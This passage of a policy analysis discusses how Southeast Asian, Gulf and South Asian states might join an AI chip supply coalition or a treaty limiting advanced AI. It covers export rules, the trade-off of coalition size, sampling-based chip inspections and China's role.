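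Malaysia has good economic reasons to cooperate. Its exports to the United States were worth RM233 billion in 2025 and had passed that total by September 2026, according to Lowyat.NET's *Anwar*. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the second finance minister said of the new rules, "We will comply." The direct cost seems bearable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that its worst case would cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, and the economy was growing by 5.5% in the third quarter.

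Anwar has also set a limit on cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, he told parliament on 1 December that he could accept a requirement for American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept the same limit on Chinese companies, which he said must be free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

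The first condition does not appear in lawyers' summaries of the November rule, which describe licences and customer checks but no requirement to send every American chip to the United States. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand or simplifying a complicated one. Taken literally, the condition would stop Intel from shipping processors from Penang to server makers in Taiwan. The head of Malaysia's semiconductor association supports Anwar's position but wants Washington to specify which chips it considers critical, according to The Star's *Malaysia must stay neutral on chips issue* (2026).

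Malaysia would probably accept obligations that come with American chips, especially if someone else helped pay for meeting them. In The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, Anwar said foreign investors who want help protecting their supply chains should pay for it. Malaysia would be much less likely to join a coalition that required it to exclude Chinese companies.

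### A Philippine hub, and two states that have not signed

The Philippines is the most closely aligned of the Southeast Asian states in the table. It is a US treaty ally and has a long-running dispute with China in the South China Sea. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that Pax Silica could change the region's security arrangements as well as its supply chains.

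The government also expects jobs. It plans an industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, which would be the first site that any Pax Silica member has developed under the initiative. Mondaq reports that the state agency in charge is offering tenants a two-year break from lease payments and expects $40–70 billion of investment. That would be roughly four to six times the cost of Tata's fab at Dholera. But the figure is an estimate of what companies might invest, and it is not yet clear that the hub can attract a major chip plant.

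Opponents say the project could damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. Mondaq also raises concerns about water for a large data centre and about tax breaks that investors may not need. Two senators have started inquiries. The climate activist Greta Thunberg joined the campaign in November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The article refers to a framework for the hub that is separate from the April declaration and that officials hoped to sign by the end of 2026. Giving up 1,620 hectares of land can cause a government much more political trouble at home than signing a declaration. An agreement that brought foreign inspectors into the country could meet similar resistance.

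Vietnam has more reason to stay out. Its defence policy rules out military alliances and siding with one country against another, and the government gives the United States and China the same top diplomatic rank. Vietnam might join a pact to attract investment but would be wary of one aimed at China. Staying out may also be risky, since the US commerce secretary can add countries to the five named in the November rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

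Saudi Arabia has dealt directly with Washington. It signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, and Humain gets its chips through American licences. As long as these arrangements work, signing Pax Silica would add little.

### Why not keep the coalition small?

Every government whose consent is essential can hold up an agreement. Suppose each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* agree is:

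*P = 0.9ⁿ*

This gives 59% with five governments and 8% with 24. The second figure is too low, because governments influence one another and a serious AI accident could persuade many of them at once. Still, a treaty that needed 24 signatures would be much harder to conclude than one that needed five.

A small group is also easier to run. The main suppliers already have export-control agencies that know the companies involved. They could agree on how to punish a violator without negotiating with states that sell to it. Fewer officials would also have access to secret designs and customer records.

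But the calculation only counts governments that can block the agreement. Admitting a state without giving it a veto has a much smaller downside. The case for a small coalition is therefore mostly a case for limiting the number of vetoes, and it doesn't settle what to do about states that wouldn't have one.

**Countries outside the coalition** could host AI systems that its members had agreed not to run. This already concerns Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about 3 GW of data centres over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That is nearly three times the capacity now running in the six Gulf states.

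Suppliers can respond to this by attaching conditions to the chips. Under the November rule, on which Malaysia had no vote, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it uses newly supplied advanced chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts using them for such a customer. Operators that already serve these companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

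Such a rule would need major changes before it could support an AI agreement. It applies based on who is renting the chips, whereas an agreement would require knowing what the chips are used for. An American company could train a dangerous model in Johor without breaking the rule. The threshold is also 47 times the 16 H100s in the draft treaty described earlier. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, though chips so far apart would be hard to combine for a large training run.

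Inspections could fill much of this gap, and they needn't be expensive. Suppose an inspector has a list of the serial numbers that should be in a hall and checks *k* of them at random. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

*P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 5% of the chips in a hall are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of noticing, whether the hall holds 5,000 chips or 86,000. If only 1% are missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. But someone has to supply a list of the chips that should be there, and the host has to let the inspector in. The customer names that Malaysia has requested from Washington would help inspectors decide where to look, but would not identify the chips that should be there.

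The coalition can respond to **re-export** by selling fewer chips to the country that leaks them. Washington says it may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting. This threat should work well on Malaysia, which sells so much to the United States, but less well on a state with little American trade. These penalties can also punish a whole economy for the actions of a few companies that the government may not have known about. Sharing customer records would cost less and probably catch more smugglers.

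**New producers** are the hardest case for a small coalition. Conditions on American chips do little about a Chinese company that packages Chinese processors in Malaysia for the Chinese market, which is the kind of investment Anwar insists on allowing. The coalition would have time to react to a modern fab, which takes years to build and needs machines that the Netherlands or Japan can refuse to sell. If it relied on equipment controls, it would have less warning of a packaging plant, which takes less time to build and uses simpler machines. In an agreement meant to last ten or twenty years, a state with a growing packaging industry and no reason to cooperate could become a serious weakness.

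Another drawback for the host is that the supplier can change the conditions at any time. The Biden administration published worldwide limits on AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them, and replaced them in November 2026. The UAE's terms changed twice in the year to November 2026. A host that spends money on compliance can't be sure of getting chips the next year, so it has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. A treaty that guaranteed supplies to states that kept its rules would weaken that reason, even without giving them a vote.

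### Membership, conditions and inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A buyer could then qualify by passing known tests instead of negotiating with Washington each time, but it would have to accept standards that others had largely written.

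The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The United States and China would lead its coalition, which would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. Members could also act against a state that tried to build superintelligence, even if it hadn't joined. With a threshold as low as 16 H100s, the plan would need to involve almost any country with a modern data centre, so it depends far more on host countries than Pax Silica does.

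These proposals and the experience of 2026 suggest that a state can take part in a coalition in several ways.

| | Full member | State under supply conditions | Inspected host |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | The coalition's limits on AI and on its own exports | Terms attached to the chips, machines or licences it buys | Inspectors in its data centres or packaging plants |
| Say over the rules | A vote | None | It can bargain over access |
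| What it gets | Influence and more secure supplies | Chips, while the supplier is satisfied | Chips, and proof that it isn't cheating |
| Main weakness | It may block decisions or leave | It may hide chips or find another supplier | It may shut the inspectors out |
| Closest example in 2026 | None, since no such coalition exists | Malaysia, under the November rule | The UAE, where an American official helps look for smuggling |

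A state can accept both supply conditions and inspections without becoming a member, as India did with its imported reactors. India's nuclear history also shows why conditions need inspections. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. In response to the test, supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

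The roles could also change over time. A coalition could promise a vote to any state that reached, say, 5% of one production step for accelerators and accepted the full export rules. Malaysia might reach that share through Penang around 2030. The promise would give newcomers a reason to build inside the coalition, and the founders would not have to give them a veto before they had anything to withhold. The founders would have to accept losing some influence later, which established members usually dislike.

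### Joining with China or against it

Whether these states would join depends heavily on China's position. Pax Silica mostly shows how they view an American-led group that excludes China. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An agreement to limit AI might be quite different. That same month, the United States and China were discussing how to warn each other of AI safety problems, though their emergency channel was not yet working.

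If the United States and China jointly led an agreement, Malaysia and Vietnam could join without taking sides, and Chinese companies in Malaysia would have to follow the same rules as American ones. Anwar's main objection would largely disappear. If the coalition were directed against China, Malaysia and Vietnam would probably accept whatever conditions came with their chips and refuse to go further.

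India might react the other way. It has a disputed border with China and has joined the Quad partly to balance Chinese power, so rules written by the two largest AI powers could remind it of the nuclear treaty it rejected. It would probably demand a vote as a condition of joining. The Gulf states have fewer disputes with either side, but they have ordered gigawatts of data centres, assuming they can fill them. They would be most reluctant to join an agreement that froze the world's computing capacity before their chips arrived.
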